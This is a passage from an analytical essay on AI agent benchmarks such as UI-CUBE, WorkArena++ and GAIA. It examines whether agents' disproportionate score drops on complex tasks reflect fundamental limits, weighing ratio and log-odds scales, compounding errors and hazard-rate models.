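| Gemini 3.1 Pro (best agent) | 72.1% | 44.5% | 27.6 | 38% |
| GPT-5.4-mini (weakest agent) | 33.1% | 15.2% | 17.9 | 54% |
| Average of six agents | 55.8% | 32.9% | 22.9 | 41% |

This decline is disproportionate, as Gemini's ratio to people on their cold attempts falls from 0.94 to 0.67. The human loss on cold attempts is uncertain. With 140 attempts per version, it is between about 0 and 20 points if the attempts are independent, but even 20 points is less than the agents' average loss.

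Yin and colleagues describe the agents' losses as three to five times the human loss, which is true when the baseline is the humans' warm attempts. The agents started every run with no memory of the task, so the humans' cold attempts are the closer comparison, and against those the agents' losses are about two to three times as large. Participants may have used the real websites that these ones imitate, so even their cold attempts may not have been true first encounters.

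The table also shows why comparing drops in points can mislead. GPT-5.4-mini lost the fewest points of the six agents because it started with the lowest score, but it lost more than half of that score. *VisGym* (2026) has the same problem. It runs visual puzzles in easy and hard settings, and some of its smallest gaps are on puzzles where models already scored close to zero in the easy setting.

Looking only at the tasks an agent solved in the clean version brings back a little of the circularity. GPT-5.4-mini failed 68.0% of those tasks once the obstacle was there. These failures made up 22.5% of all tasks, but its pass rate fell by only 17.9 points, so it must have passed nearly 5% of all tasks with the obstacle after failing them without it. Some results evidently change from one run to the next for reasons unrelated to the obstacle. The 68.0% includes such changes only when they go from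 pass to fail, while the 54% in the table includes both directions.

The study also measured how much each obstacle slowed people down. For each task, Yin and colleagues took the natural logarithm of the ratio of the warm time on the altered version to the warm time on the clean one. For a person who needs 30 seconds on the clean site and 40 on the altered one, this is ln(40/30), or 0.29. A value of zero means no delay. Overall, the median warm time rose 23%, from 32.3 to 39.7 seconds, and the median cold time rose 8%. On some tasks, the obstacle slowed people by almost nothing, while the agents' average score fell from full marks to zero.

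These times are more reliable averaged across tasks than for any single task. To stop people from learning the task on the clean site, the study always gave the two versions to different participants, so each task's added time also reflects how fast two individuals work, which can differ a lot. When a second person repeated some of the tasks, their number of clicks and other browser events was a median of 1.58 times the first person's.

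A matched pair only works if the right answer is the same in both versions, and in one published example it doesn't seem to be. The instruction is to put the cheapest item in the electronics section in the cart. The altered shop adds three cables at the same lowest price of $7.99 as the original one. All four fit the instruction, but the grader accepts only the original, so someone can fail without making a mistake. Testing people on both versions helps to reveal such faults, because they would lower human scores too. On their warm attempts, people did lose more points when they had to tell the right item from lookalikes than on any other kind of obstacle. They lost 15.6 points, while the six agents lost between 14.3 and 34.5.

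## The argument from a falling ratio

Most benchmarks, including *UI-CUBE* (Cristescu, Talmacel and colleagues, 2025), have no matched pairs like those of Yin and colleagues. In *UI-CUBE*, agents reached 68 to 87% of human performance on simple office-software tasks and 15 to 32% on complex ones. Cristescu, Talmacel and colleagues nevertheless took this disproportionate decline as evidence of fundamental limits in how agents remember, plan and keep track of their work.

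### UI-CUBE's tasks and scores

UI-CUBE has 226 tasks. The 136 simple ones each test a single kind of control, such as a pop-up calendar, a clock face or a searchable dropdown list. Of the 90 complex tasks, 50 involve copying information or carrying out a business process, for example raising the salaries of everyone hired before a certain date. The other 40 use imitations of five office programs, with eight tasks each: Salesforce (customer records), SAP (stock), Concur (expenses), Workday (staff requests) and a Kanban board, which tracks work as cards in columns. A program checks the application's final state or a submitted answer and gives credit only if it is correct.

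All the listed authors work for UiPath, a company that sells automation software, and three of the five agents are versions of its own Screen Agent. This pairs a language model that plans the work with vision models that turn each planned action into a position on the screen. UiPath tried it with three different planners. The other two agents came from Anthropic and OpenAI. Each agent attempted the tasks at three screen resolutions, with these success rates (simple tier / complex tier, in %):

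| Resolution | Claude Computer Use 4.0 | OpenAI computer-use-preview | Screen Agent with Gemini 2.5 Flash | Screen Agent with GPT-5 mini | Screen Agent with GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1024 × 768 | 89.0 / 11.9 | 91.2 / 11.9 | 84.6 / 10.5 | 90.4 / 13.4 | 94.1 / 17.9 |
| 1080p | 73.5 / 11.9 | 84.6 / 16.4 | 82.4 / 13.4 | 89.0 / 26.9 | 91.2 / 28.4 |
| 4K | 37.5 / 4.5 | 35.3 / 3.0 | 39.0 / 11.9 | 51.5 / 14.9 | 69.1 / 11.9 |
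| Average | 66.7 / 9.5 | 70.3 / 10.5 | 68.6 / 11.9 | 77.0 / 18.4 | 84.8 / 19.4 |

People who had never used the applications scored 97.9% on the simple tier and 61.2% on the complex one. Dividing the averages in the last row by these two figures gives the published ranges.

UiPath's agent took the top two places in both tiers. Cristescu and colleagues also recommend splitting complex work into simple steps that agents can handle, which suits UiPath because it sells software for managing such workflows. This commercial interest is a reason to check the study carefully, but the scores do little to promote UiPath's product, since its best agent failed four out of five complex tasks.

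### The three steps

Cristescu and colleagues call the change in the human-relative ratio their key insight. Their argument runs as follows:

1. If agents were simply somewhat worse than people, they would keep about the same share of human performance on simple and complex tasks.
2. Their share fell from 68–87% to 15–32%.
3. Agents therefore have fundamental limits in memory, planning and state tracking that set them apart from people.

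State tracking means knowing where a task stands, for example which invoices are already done. The paper makes a second claim by calling these limits "fundamental", since it contrasts them with gaps that better training or prompting could close. If an agent had a poor memory in 2025 and a much better one after more training, the diagnosis would have been correct, but the limit would not have been fundamental.

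The first step is an assumption, and the paper gives no evidence for it. The ratio could also fall without any new weakness, for instance because small errors add up over a longer task. Even if the assumption is correct, the third step needs a reason to pick memory, planning and state tracking over other possible causes. The cause can't be inferred from the ratio, because an agent that loses its place and an agent that misses small buttons can both score 19%.

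The paper's error analysis is more useful here because it describes what went wrong in failed runs. Agents lost track of repeated procedures, redoing some items and skipping others, which fits the diagnosis well. They also clicked on the right day in the wrong month, failed to recognise unlabelled icons, scrolled only downwards when the answer was further up, and filled empty fields with invented values. Cristescu and colleagues don't report how often each error occurred, so the analysis can't show that memory and planning caused most of the fall.

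### What a constant ratio would show

The argument treats a constant ratio as a sign of an ordinary gap between agents and people. That doesn't follow, and neither does the stronger conclusion that the two fail for the same reasons.

In the expenses example, the office workers' score fell from 90% to 60% and the agent's from 72% to 48%, so the ratio stayed at 0.80. The office workers might have failed because they overlooked the currency setting, and the agent because it kept missing a small calendar button. The workers and the agent might even have failed mostly different tasks. If the software maker enlarged the button, only the agent's score would rise.

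Conversely, the ratio can fall even when people and agents have the same weakness. Suppose the only cause of failure is losing track of which receipts are already entered. The simple tier has one receipt, so everybody succeeds and the ratio is 1. The complex tier has thirty, and 60% of people finish without a mistake but only 20% of agents do. The ratio drops to 0.33 because the weakness is more severe in the agents.

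So neither a constant nor a falling ratio shows whether agents and humans fail for the same reasons. Finding out requires comparing individual failures. UI-CUBE allows a limited comparison, since Cristescu and colleagues also list likely reasons for the human failures: complicated instructions, unfamiliar programs, long sequences in which one slip ruined the result, and syntax errors in answers that people had to type in JSON, a strict format for structured data. At least one of these, unfamiliarity with the program, also appears among the agents' errors.

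### How large was the fall?

The second step is a measurement, and several details of the study affect it.

The ratio depends heavily on screen resolution. At 1080p the best agent's ratio is 91.2/97.9, or 0.93, on the simple tier and 28.4/61.2, or 0.46, on the complex one. The published maximum of 32% for the complex tier is lower than 0.46 because it averages all three resolutions. At 4K the same agent solved fewer than half as many complex tasks as at 1080p, although the tasks required no more memory or planning. Cristescu and colleagues attribute the losses at high resolution to agents misjudging where things are on the screen. They use the 1080p runs to compare agents' steps with people's, so these runs are probably the fairest for comparing success as well.

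Every agent did at least as well on complex tasks at 1080p as on the smallest screen, although all of them did worse on simple tasks, some slightly and some much worse. A larger screen shows more of a table at once, so an agent has less to remember between screens, which would fit the memory explanation. But the agent also scrolls less and so needs fewer steps, which would help if the number of steps was limited.

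UiPath's own web page about the benchmark gives such a limit: each agent had at most 50 steps per task. People needed more than that on average in three groups of complex tasks:

| Group | Human success rate | Average human steps |
|---|---|---|
| Business processes | 50.0% | 75.4 |
| Copy-paste | 53.3% | 72.9 |
| Salesforce | 62.5% | 55.5 |
| Concur | 50.0% | 34.1 |
| SAP | 50.0% | 33.6 |
| Workday | 62.5% | 14.3 |
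| Kanban board | 100% | 3.8 |

These averages include detours, so a task that took people 75 steps may be possible in 40. Even so, a limit of 50 steps would probably have stopped agents on many tasks before they could finish. The human testers apparently had no such limit.

It is unclear whether the runs in the paper had the same limit, because the paper describes a setting for the maximum number of steps but does not give its value. It also reports that people averaged 41.4 steps on complex tasks and that agents at 1080p took 1.2 to 2.1 times as many, or roughly 50 to 87. An average of 87 is impossible under a limit of 50 if the two documents count steps in the same way. Their scores for the simple tier are identical, but for the complex tier UiPath's page gives averages of 8.7 to 17.4% and the paper gives 9.5 to 19.4%. UiPath may have run or scored the complex tasks again, perhaps with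 a higher limit.

If the paper's runs did have a higher step limit, the extra steps helped very little, since the best agent gained only two percentage points. If the limit was the same, it could explain a large part of the fall in the ratio. To keep its ratio of 0.93 on the complex tier, the best agent would have needed to score 57% at 1080p instead of 28.4%. To explain the whole fall, the limit would have to account for about 40% of the agent's failures. That is conceivable, because more than half of the complex tasks belong to groups in which people averaged over 70 steps.

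The scores also may not cover all the complex tasks. Allowing for rounding, all the agents' complex-tier scores at single resolutions are whole multiples of 1/67. For example, 11.9% is 8/67 and 28.4% is 19/67, while no whole number of tasks out of 90 gives either figure. This suggests that UiPath scored agents on only 67 of the 90 complex tasks, though the paper doesn't mention leaving any out.

The human results seem to cover a different number of tasks. A success rate of 53.3% on copy-paste tasks could be 16 out of 30, but no whole number of successes out of the 40 tasks that UiPath lists gives that rate. The reported average of 149.2 seconds per complex task also comes out exactly if people attempted 80 complex tasks, including 30 copy-paste tasks. If both inferences are right, the ratio divides a score on 67 tasks by a score on 80.

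Cristescu and colleagues designed the Kanban tasks as part of the complex tier, but their table of human results lists them under simple tasks. The human average of 61.2% is the plain average of the seven groups above, so it counts Kanban as complex. Without Kanban, the human average is 54.7%. If the agents' 67 tasks did not include Kanban, the fair ratio for the best agent at 1080p would be 0.52 instead of 0.46.

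Of these corrections, only the one for the step limit might come close to removing the fall. The best agent's ratio would have stayed at 0.93 only if people had scored about 30% on the complex tasks, half their actual score. Chance is also an implausible explanation. With 67 agent attempts and 80 human ones, the 95% interval around 0.46 runs from roughly 0.27 to 0.66. The agents very probably fell further behind people on the complex tasks as UiPath ran them, though by less than the published ratios suggest.

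### The same pattern on other benchmarks

Cristescu and colleagues argue that the decline can't be a quirk of their own tasks, because other benchmarks show it too. Their main example is WorkArena++ (Boisvert, Thakkar and colleagues, 2024), which is built on ServiceNow, a program that companies use for support tickets, equipment orders and similar office work. The benchmark has three levels. Level 1, taken from an earlier benchmark, consists of single operations such as filling in a form with given values. Level 2 combines several operations into a workflow, such as setting up an account and a laptop for a new employee, and the agent is given the steps. Level 3 has the same workflows, but the agent receives only a ticket and has to look up the procedure in the company's knowledge base.

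OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 42.7% on level 1, 3.0% on level 2 and zero on level 3, while people scored 93.9% across levels 2 and 3. Boisvert and colleagues didn't test people on level 1, which they considered trivial for humans, so the ratio of GPT-4o's score to the human score is unknown for that level. If people would have scored close to 100%, the ratio fell from about 0.43 on level 1 to 0.03 on level 2.

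This looks like strong support for UI-CUBE's second step, but it is less informative about the third. All seven of GPT-4o's successes on level 2 were on tasks that Boisvert and colleagues had written to test memorization, in which the agent has to carry details from one page to another. An agent whose main problem was memory should have done especially badly on those. The testers also limited GPT-4o to 50 steps per task, for budget reasons, and their software cut off the end of a web page's description if it was too long. Boisvert and colleagues estimated that 50 steps were enough for most tasks, but a failure caused by a missing part of a page could look like poor planning in the results.

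The second example is *CRMArena-Pro* (2025), a benchmark of sales and customer-service work. According to Cristescu and colleagues, leading agents succeeded on about 58% of its tasks when they received everything in one message and 35% when the task took several rounds of conversation. Those agents kept 60% of their score, while UI-CUBE's best agent kept 23% of its average score from the simple tier to the complex tier. Cristescu and colleagues cite no human scores for the two CRMArena-Pro settings, and people might also do worse when they have to draw the details out of a customer. Without a human baseline, we can't tell whether the agents' drop is disproportionate.

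GAIA, which Grégoire Mialon and colleagues introduced in 2023, has human scores at every level. Its 466 questions require searching the web, reading files and combining the results, and are sorted into three levels by roughly how many steps and tools they need. People answered 94%, 92% and 87% correctly at the three levels. GPT-4 with plug-ins answered 30%, 10% and 0% correctly, so the ratio of its score to the human score fell from 0.32 to 0.11 to 0. This is a cleaner example of a disproportionate decline than either of the two Cristescu and colleagues chose.

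Three benchmarks show similar declines, so faulty UI-CUBE tasks probably didn't produce the whole effect. But the agreement doesn't show that memory or planning is the cause, because agents of the same period could have done badly on all three benchmarks due to any problem that gets worse as tasks get longer. It also doesn't show whether the next models would have the same trouble.

### How later models scored

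UI-CUBE's own results give some evidence that the limits were not fundamental. UiPath tested its Screen Agent with three planners, and its description of the agent was otherwise the same. At 1080p, the complex-tier score was 13.4% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 28.4% with GPT-5. Changing the language model more than doubled the score, which is hard to reconcile with a limit in the agent's architecture. If "architecture" means the design of the language models themselves, the comparison is weaker evidence, because their makers publish little about that design.

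WorkArena++ provides a better test because several models have run in the same agent program. The middle four rows below come from leaderboard entries dated August 2025, which jaiswala uploaded to the model-sharing site Hugging Face in *new-results*. The first row and the human scores are from Boisvert and colleagues.

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Share of level 1 score kept on level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
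| GPT-4o | 42.7% | 3.0% | 0% | 7% |
| GPT-5-nano | 40.6% | 3.4% | – | 8% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 63.3% | 40.4% | – | 64% |
| GPT-5-mini | 60.6% | 47.7% | – | 79% |
| GPT-5 | 79.1% | 69.4% | 11.5% | 88% |
| People | – | 93.9% | 93.9% | |

GPT-5-nano, the smallest model in its family, scores almost the same as GPT-4o. GPT-5 combined simple operations into a workflow using the same program, the same kind of page description and the same instructions as GPT-5-nano, although the other two models' scores alone might well suggest that agents can't do this. GPT-5's level 1 run allowed 30 steps instead of the standard 15, but the extra steps could only have raised its level 1 score and made the fall to level 2 look larger.

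These results predate UI-CUBE, which appeared in November 2025. Cristescu and colleagues cited GPT-4o's 3% as confirmation that fundamental constraints caused the decline, even though GPT-5, the planner in their best agent, had reached 69.4% on the same level three months earlier.

Not every later model did as well. In *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization*, Lù and Reddy (2026) found that Google's Gemini 3 Pro matched GPT-5 on the single operations of level 1, with 79.7%, but scored only about half as much, 41.6%, on the workflows of level 2. They used 185 of the level 2 tasks. Every model they tested scored zero on the 57 that involve reading a dashboard, and these tasks account for more than half of Gemini 3 Pro's level 2 failures. Models that differ so much in ability might all fail because of a real weakness they share. The cause might also be a fault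 in the tasks or in the way the models received the page, especially as Gemini 3 Pro scored 82.5% on the level 1 tasks that involve reading a chart.

Lù and Reddy also list earlier scores from the same agent program. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model of GPT-4o's generation, scored 38.8% on a subset of 147 level 2 tasks, where GPT-4o scored 7.5%. So the near-total collapse on level 2 did not affect all the leading models of the time.

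GAIA's scores moved in the same direction. In February 2025 OpenAI reported that its deep research agent answered 74%, 69% and 48% of the questions on the three levels. The ratio of these scores to the original human scores falls from 0.79 to 0.75 to 0.55, which is still a disproportionate decline but a much smaller one than GPT-4's. On a separate set of office tasks, *WorkBench Revisited* (2026) found that the best agent's success rate rose from 43% in 2024 to 97.7% in 2026, when the best agent was Claude Fable 5. With so few failures left, the improvement can't have been limited to easy tasks.

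The published UI-CUBE tier scores are for the 2025 agents. UiPath has since switched its Screen Agent from GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.5. In a press release, UiPath (2026) announced that the new version had taken first place on OSWorld-Verified, a version of the OSWorld desktop benchmark. The GPT-5 version had ranked second there the previous September. The release includes no UI-CUBE result, so we can't tell from it how the newer agent does on the complex tier.

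The best remaining evidence for a specific weakness comes from the last two levels of WorkArena++, which contain the same workflows and so work almost like the matched pairs of Yin and colleagues. People scored 93.9% on both levels, so having to find the procedure in the knowledge base did not measurably lower their score. GPT-5 fell from 69.4% to 11.5%, and its ratio to the human score fell from 0.74 to 0.12. Its level 3 run departed from the standard protocol, and the human scores come from a smaller sample of tasks, but a fall that large is hard to explain by either.

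GPT-4o's results could not have revealed this problem, because a model that scores 3% on level 2 can score only slightly lower on level 3. GPT-5's results locate the difficulty more precisely than UI-CUBE's tiers do. It could carry out most of the workflows when it had the steps, and it usually failed when it first had to find and keep track of them. This fits part of what Cristescu and colleagues suspected about memory and planning. It doesn't support their claim that better training can't help, because the same claim about GPT-4o's failures on level 2 would have been wrong within about a year.

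## Two ways a ratio can fall without a new weakness

The argument from UI-CUBE's falling ratio assumes that an agent simply somewhat worse than people would keep the same share of their score as tasks get harder. That share can fall for two reasons even if the agent has no new weakness on the harder tasks. One is the choice of scale, since a gap that grows by one measure may shrink by another. The other is task length, because small errors add up over a long task.

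### One decline on four scales

The table compares people with UI-CUBE's best agent, UiPath's Screen Agent with GPT-5. The agent's scores are averages over three screen resolutions.

| | Simple tier | Complex tier |
|---|---|---|
| People | 97.9% | 61.2% |
| Best agent | 84.8% | 19.4% |
| Human-relative ratio | 0.87 | 0.32 |
| Gap in percentage points | 13 | 42 |
| Agent's failure rate divided by people's | 7.2 | 2.1 |
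| Gap in log-odds | 2.12 | 1.88 |

The agent falls far behind people by the ratio and by the gap in points. But it failed about seven times as often as people on simple tasks and only twice as often on complex ones, so it came closer by that measure. The gap in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of the success rate to the failure rate, also narrowed. On the simple tier, the log-odds are ln(97.9/2.1) = 3.84 for people and ln(84.8/15.2) = 1.72 for the agent, a gap of 2.12.

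These figures all come from the same four scores, but some show the agent falling further behind and others don't. *On the interpretation of removable interactions* (Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues, 2011) gives an everyday example of this effect. A driver with 100 kilometres to go saves 30 minutes by speeding up from 40 to 50 km/h, but only about 14 minutes from the same 10 km/h increase between 60 and 70 km/h.

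Statisticians say that two factors interact when the effect of one depends on the other, as when harder tasks lower an agent's scores more than they lower people's. In *On interpretation of interactions*, the psychologist Geoffrey Loftus (1978) imagined a memory experiment with two study conditions and a test after either 5 or 20 seconds. Scores are lower after 20 seconds in both conditions, but the drop is larger in the second. This doesn't show that people forget faster in the second condition, because forgetting is a loss of stored information and the experiment measures only the chance of a correct answer. Loftus drew four curves that could relate the two. For the same scores, people forget faster in the second condition under two of the curves, equally fast in both conditions under another, and more slowly in the second under the last.

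An agent's memory and planning likewise can't be observed directly. Cristescu and colleagues measured how often agents finished tasks, and nobody knows how that rate varies with the quality of an agent's memory.

If more ability always means a higher score, no change of scale can remove a pattern in which two scores swap order between conditions, or are equal in one condition and unequal in the other. For example, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 scored almost the same on the single operations of WorkArena++, but GPT-5 scored far higher on the workflows. The gap between them is larger on the workflows on any scale. In UI-CUBE, however, the agent scored below people on both tiers, and both the agent and people scored lower on the complex tier, so some scale exists on which their declines are equal.

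Wagenmakers and colleagues looked at textbooks and journal articles, questioned students and faculty, and found that psychologists were still largely unaware of the problem 33 years after Loftus described it. Domingue et al. (2022) warn that standard statistical models can also produce interactions that don't exist, because the outcome scale does not meet the models' assumptions.

### When one test separates groups better than another

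Loren and Jean Chapman met a related problem in schizophrenia research. Patients do worse than other people on almost every kind of task, so researchers look for specific impairments by finding tasks on which patients do *especially* badly. In a 1973 article, the Chapmans argued that most such findings were suspect, because some tests separate able from less able people better than others do. A general deficit produces a larger difference on those tests, so it looks like a specific one. Chapman and Chapman (1984), in *This Week's Citation Classic*, add that the tests that separate people best tend to consist of questions of medium difficulty.

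Scores can differ only a little on an easy test, because even weak test-takers pass most of it, or on a very hard test, because nearly everyone fails. The table shows what would happen if an agent's log-odds of success were 2.12 below people's at every level of difficulty.

| People | Agent | Gap in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97.9% | 84.8% | 13 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 52% | 38 | 0.58 |
| 75% | 26% | 49 | 0.35 |
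| 61.2% | 16% | 45 | 0.26 |
| 10% | 1.3% | 9 | 0.13 |

The agent has the same deficit throughout, but the gap rises from 13 points to 49 and then shrinks to 9, while the ratio keeps falling. An evaluator who saw only the rows for 97.9% and 61.2% might conclude that the agent has a special weakness on complex tasks. UI-CUBE's best agent scored 19.4% on the complex tier, slightly above this agent's 16%.

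Chapman and Chapman's remedy is to match the tests for reliability and difficulty, based only on the scores of people without the disorder. The firm with the expenses software could write two sets of tasks, one of which requires remembering many more details, such that office workers score 75% on each. If the agent then scored much lower on the memory tasks, a general deficit would be a poor explanation. To match the sets, evaluators also need to know how well each one separates strong from weak test-takers. A later simulation study, *Limitations of true score variance to measure discriminating power*, examines the weaknesses of one proposed measure of this.

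Unequal familiarity with the test material can also look like a specific weakness, as Baron and Treiman (1980) point out in *Some problems in the study of differences in cognitive processes*. If one group knows the material of one test better than the other group does, it will do relatively well on that test, whatever ability the test is supposed to measure. In UI-CUBE, this could favor either people or agents, since both found some of the programs unfamiliar.

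### The case for log-odds

Item response theory gives a reason to prefer log-odds to the other scales. Test designers use it to estimate each test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty together. In its simplest form, the log-odds of success equal the test-taker's ability minus the question's difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) apply a version of this to AI agents and describe METR's method of tracking progress as a special case that uses the logarithm of the time people need as a proxy for difficulty.

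Suppose a person has an ability of 4 and an agent has an ability of 2. On a task of difficulty 1, their log-odds of success are 3 and 1, or success rates of 95% and 73%. On a task of difficulty 4, their log-odds are 0 and −2, or 50% and 12%. The log-odds gap is 2 on both tasks because the difficulty cancels out in the subtraction, but the human-relative ratio falls from 0.77 to 0.24.

On this theory, an agent that is "simply somewhat worse" than people keeps a constant log-odds gap, and its ratio falls as tasks get harder, so an agent whose ratio stays constant is catching up. In the expenses example, the agent's scores of 72% and 48% were both 0.80 of the office workers' scores, but its log-odds gap shrank from 1.25 to 0.49. Cristescu and colleagues therefore set a rather demanding standard when they treat a constant ratio as the normal case in the first step of their argument.

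However, the gap in log-odds stays constant only if the same tasks are hard for people and agents, to the same degree. Nguyen and Fithian fitted their model to 26 AI systems on 228 tasks, without human test-takers. On OSWorld 2.0, difficulty for people and difficulty for agents were related, but not closely.

Also, the theory describes single tasks, whereas UI-CUBE's scores are averages over many. Suppose people succeed 99% of the time on half the tasks in a tier and 23.4% of the time on the other half, which averages 61.2%. An agent with a log-odds gap of 2.12 on every task would score 92% and 3.5%, which averages 48%. The log-odds gap between the two averages is only 0.54. A tier that mixes easy and hard tasks can therefore make an agent seem to catch up with people when it hasn't. UI-CUBE's complex tier is mixed in this way, since people scored 100% on its Kanban tasks and 50% on three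 other groups.

The most immediate problem is that log-odds are very sensitive near 100%. The human score of 97.9% appears to reflect just three failures in 136 tasks, if people tried each task once. With one more failure, the gap on the simple tier would have been about 1.81 instead of 2.12. That is below the complex tier's 1.88, so the gap would have widened slightly from the simple tier to the complex tier instead of narrowing. With one fewer failure, the simple tier's gap would have been about 2.5. The plain ratio would have stayed between 0.86 and 0.87 in all three cases.

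Allowing for chance errors in all four scores, the 95% interval for the change in the log-odds gap runs from a narrowing of about 1.7 to a widening of about 1.2. The gap also narrowed for the other four agents, but this adds little because they are compared with the same human scores. The evidence that UI-CUBE's best agent fell further behind people on complex tasks depends on the scale, though the scores don't show that it caught up.

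### The case for the plain ratio

Loftus argued that a success rate is interesting only for what it reflects about some part of a theory. That makes sense for a psychologist who studies memory, but a firm with expense claims to process cares about how many get finished. If 100 tasks like UI-CUBE's complex ones arrive, people new to the software finish about 61 and the agent about 19. The agent finishes roughly a third as many, and expressing the success rates on a different scale does not change that.

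The firm may also want to know what the failures cost. If each failure costs $50 to fix, the agent's 42 extra failures per 100 complex tasks cost about $2,100, so the gap in percentage points is the useful figure. For simple tasks that must almost never go wrong, such as entering bank details, the firm might care most that the agent fails seven times as often as people. Log-odds don't help with any of these decisions. The objection to the ratio applies when someone uses it as evidence about memory or planning, as Cristescu and colleagues do.

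### A decline that survives the change of scale

GPT-5 fell from 69.4% to 11.5% on the workflows of WorkArena++, while people stayed at 93.9%. This result does not depend on the choice of scale, because GPT-5 fell further behind people on all four measures. As the ratio fell, the gap grew from 24.5 to 82.4 percentage points, GPT-5 went from failing 5 times as often as people to 14.5 times as often, and the log-odds gap widened from 1.92 to 4.77.

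The scales agree because people scored the same on both levels. Changing the scale keeps equal scores equal and doesn't change which of an agent's two scores is lower. The human scores come from Boisvert and colleagues' test of 15 people on 98 tasks, so they are not exact, but only a large error would change the conclusion. The log-odds gap would have stayed at 1.92 only if people had scored about 47% on the harder level. The two levels also come close to the matched tests that Chapman and Chapman recommended, because people found them equally difficult.

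The evidence is weaker for GPT-4o's earlier fall on the same benchmark, because there is no human score for the single operations. The log-odds gap widened unless people would have scored above about 99.7% on them, which seems unlikely even for such easy tasks.

On Yin and colleagues' matched pairs of websites, the log-odds gap between Gemini 3.1 Pro and people on their first attempts widened from 0.23 to 0.90 when the site contained an obstacle, so the agent's decline was disproportionate by this measure too. On GAIA, the score of OpenAI's deep research agent fell as a fraction of the human score over the three levels, but the log-odds gap stayed nearly flat at 1.71, 1.64 and 1.98.

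### How small errors compound

A theory of how agents fail can settle which scale to use, and the simplest one treats a task as a chain of steps. Suppose that a person completes each step correctly with probability *h* and an agent with probability *a*, and that one wrong step ruins the task. A task of *n* steps then succeeds with probability *h*ⁿ for the person and *a*ⁿ for the agent:

human-relative ratio = *a*ⁿ / *h*ⁿ = (*a* / *h*)ⁿ

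If the agent is even slightly worse than the person at each step, *a*/*h* is less than 1, and the ratio shrinks as the task gets longer, even if neither the agent nor the person changes.

People needed an average of 5.6 steps for UI-CUBE's simple tasks and 41.4 for its complex ones. The best agent's ratio of 0.87 on the simple tier implies that *a*/*h* is about 0.975, so the agent was 2.5% less likely than a person to get each step right. Over 41.4 steps, the same disadvantage would give a ratio of 0.35, and the observed ratio was 0.32.

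| Agent | Ratio, simple tier | Predicted ratio, complex tier | Observed ratio, complex tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen Agent with GPT-5 | 0.87 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| Screen Agent with GPT-5 mini | 0.79 | 0.17 | 0.30 |
| OpenAI computer-use-preview | 0.72 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| Screen Agent with Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.70 | 0.07 | 0.19 |
| Claude Computer Use 4.0 | 0.68 | 0.06 | 0.16 |

The other four agents did better on complex tasks than this calculation predicts, so these figures show no unexplained shortfall that would suggest a special weakness in memory or planning.

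But the calculation rests on strong assumptions. Steps have to succeed or fail independently, with no chance to correct a mistake. The number of steps also has to grow by the same factor for agents as for people. This is roughly true of the best agent, which took 1.6 times as many steps as people on simple tasks and 1.7 times as many on complex ones. Steps can be harder in the complex tier as long as *a*/*h* stays the same, meaning that the added difficulty reduces both probabilities by the same proportion. They evidently were harder, since people would have scored about 85% on that tier instead of 61.2% if they had kept their simple-tier accuracy per step.

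Averaging also partly explains the close match for the best agent. Its simple-tier score varied widely with screen resolution, so a formula with such a large exponent should be applied to each resolution separately. The predicted complex-tier ratios are then 0.75 on the smallest screen, 0.59 at 1080p and 0.08 at 4K, compared with observed ratios of 0.29, 0.46 and 0.19. The three predictions average 0.47. When the predictions are calculated this way, all five agents fall somewhat short of them.

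Compounding therefore accounts for a fall from 0.87 to about 0.47, which is nearly three quarters of the total fall to 0.32. The shortfall at 1080p is small enough to be chance, but the shortfall on the smallest screen is harder to attribute to chance. A small screen requires both more memory and more steps, so either poor memory or a step limit could have caused it.

### Does the failure rate change during a task?

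Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the same idea to METR's results on 170 tasks, mostly in software and AI research, measuring task length in minutes of human working time instead of steps. If an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute that a person would need, its success rate halves every time the task gets longer by a fixed amount, called the agent's half-life. An agent with a half-life of one hour completes 50% of one-hour tasks, 25% of two-hour tasks and about 6% of four-hour tasks. Its success rate falls because longer tasks give it more chances to fail.

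Ord's curve fitted the data about as well as METR's, with one adjustable parameter instead of two. The fit suggested that long tasks consist of many subtasks that must all succeed, and that agents at the time recovered poorly from mistakes. People's success rate fell more slowly with task length than a constant failure rate predicts, though Ord noted that pooling people of different ability could produce this pattern.

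If an agent's failure rate were constant, the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time would be about a third of the length at which it succeeds half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (METR, 2025) reports that it was between a sixth and a quarter, so agents failed on short tasks more often than a constant rate would predict.

Hamilton (2026) then fitted a Weibull curve, which lets the failure rate rise or fall as a task goes on, and found a falling rate for every model. This would mean agents that get through the early part of a task become less likely to fail later. The result persuaded Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), to give up the assumption of a constant failure rate. Hamilton was more cautious. The Weibull curve fitted better than METR's for seven models and worse for seven. Long tasks in the data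 also tend to be difficult, so the effects of length and difficulty are hard to separate.

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) argues that curves like these can't show what happens within a task, because they average over tasks of different kinds. Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 10 minutes on half of its tasks and 1,000 minutes on the rest. It would complete about 47% of 100-minute tasks. If the same constant failure rate applied to all tasks, that result would imply a success rate of about 22% on 200-minute tasks, but the agent would complete about 44%. Its failure rate is constant within every task, but it seems to drop sharply because nearly all the successes on long tasks come from the half that suit the agent.

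Zhao's solution is to run each task more than once. If the failure rate is constant within a task, two runs of a 30-minute task carry the same total risk as one run of a 60-minute task with the same failure rate. The share of 30-minute tasks that an agent solves twice in two runs should then equal the share of 60-minute tasks that it solves in one. If the failure rate falls during a task, the share for 30-minute tasks should be lower, because the agent goes through the risky early part twice. If the rate rises, that share should be higher.

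In METR's data, Zhao found no clear sign of a falling failure rate for any model. For the five leading models in the older of two data releases, the results suggested a rising rate. In the newer release, the results depended on the source of the human times. When Zhao used only tasks that people had been timed on, none of the ten leading models showed a clear rise. These results depend on the assumption that the mix of easy and difficult tasks is the same at every length. Even a clear rise could mean either that agents fail more as a task goes on or that longer tasks contain harder work per minute. Zhao concludes that only testing the same task at several lengths can distinguish between these explanations.

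### The same work at different lengths

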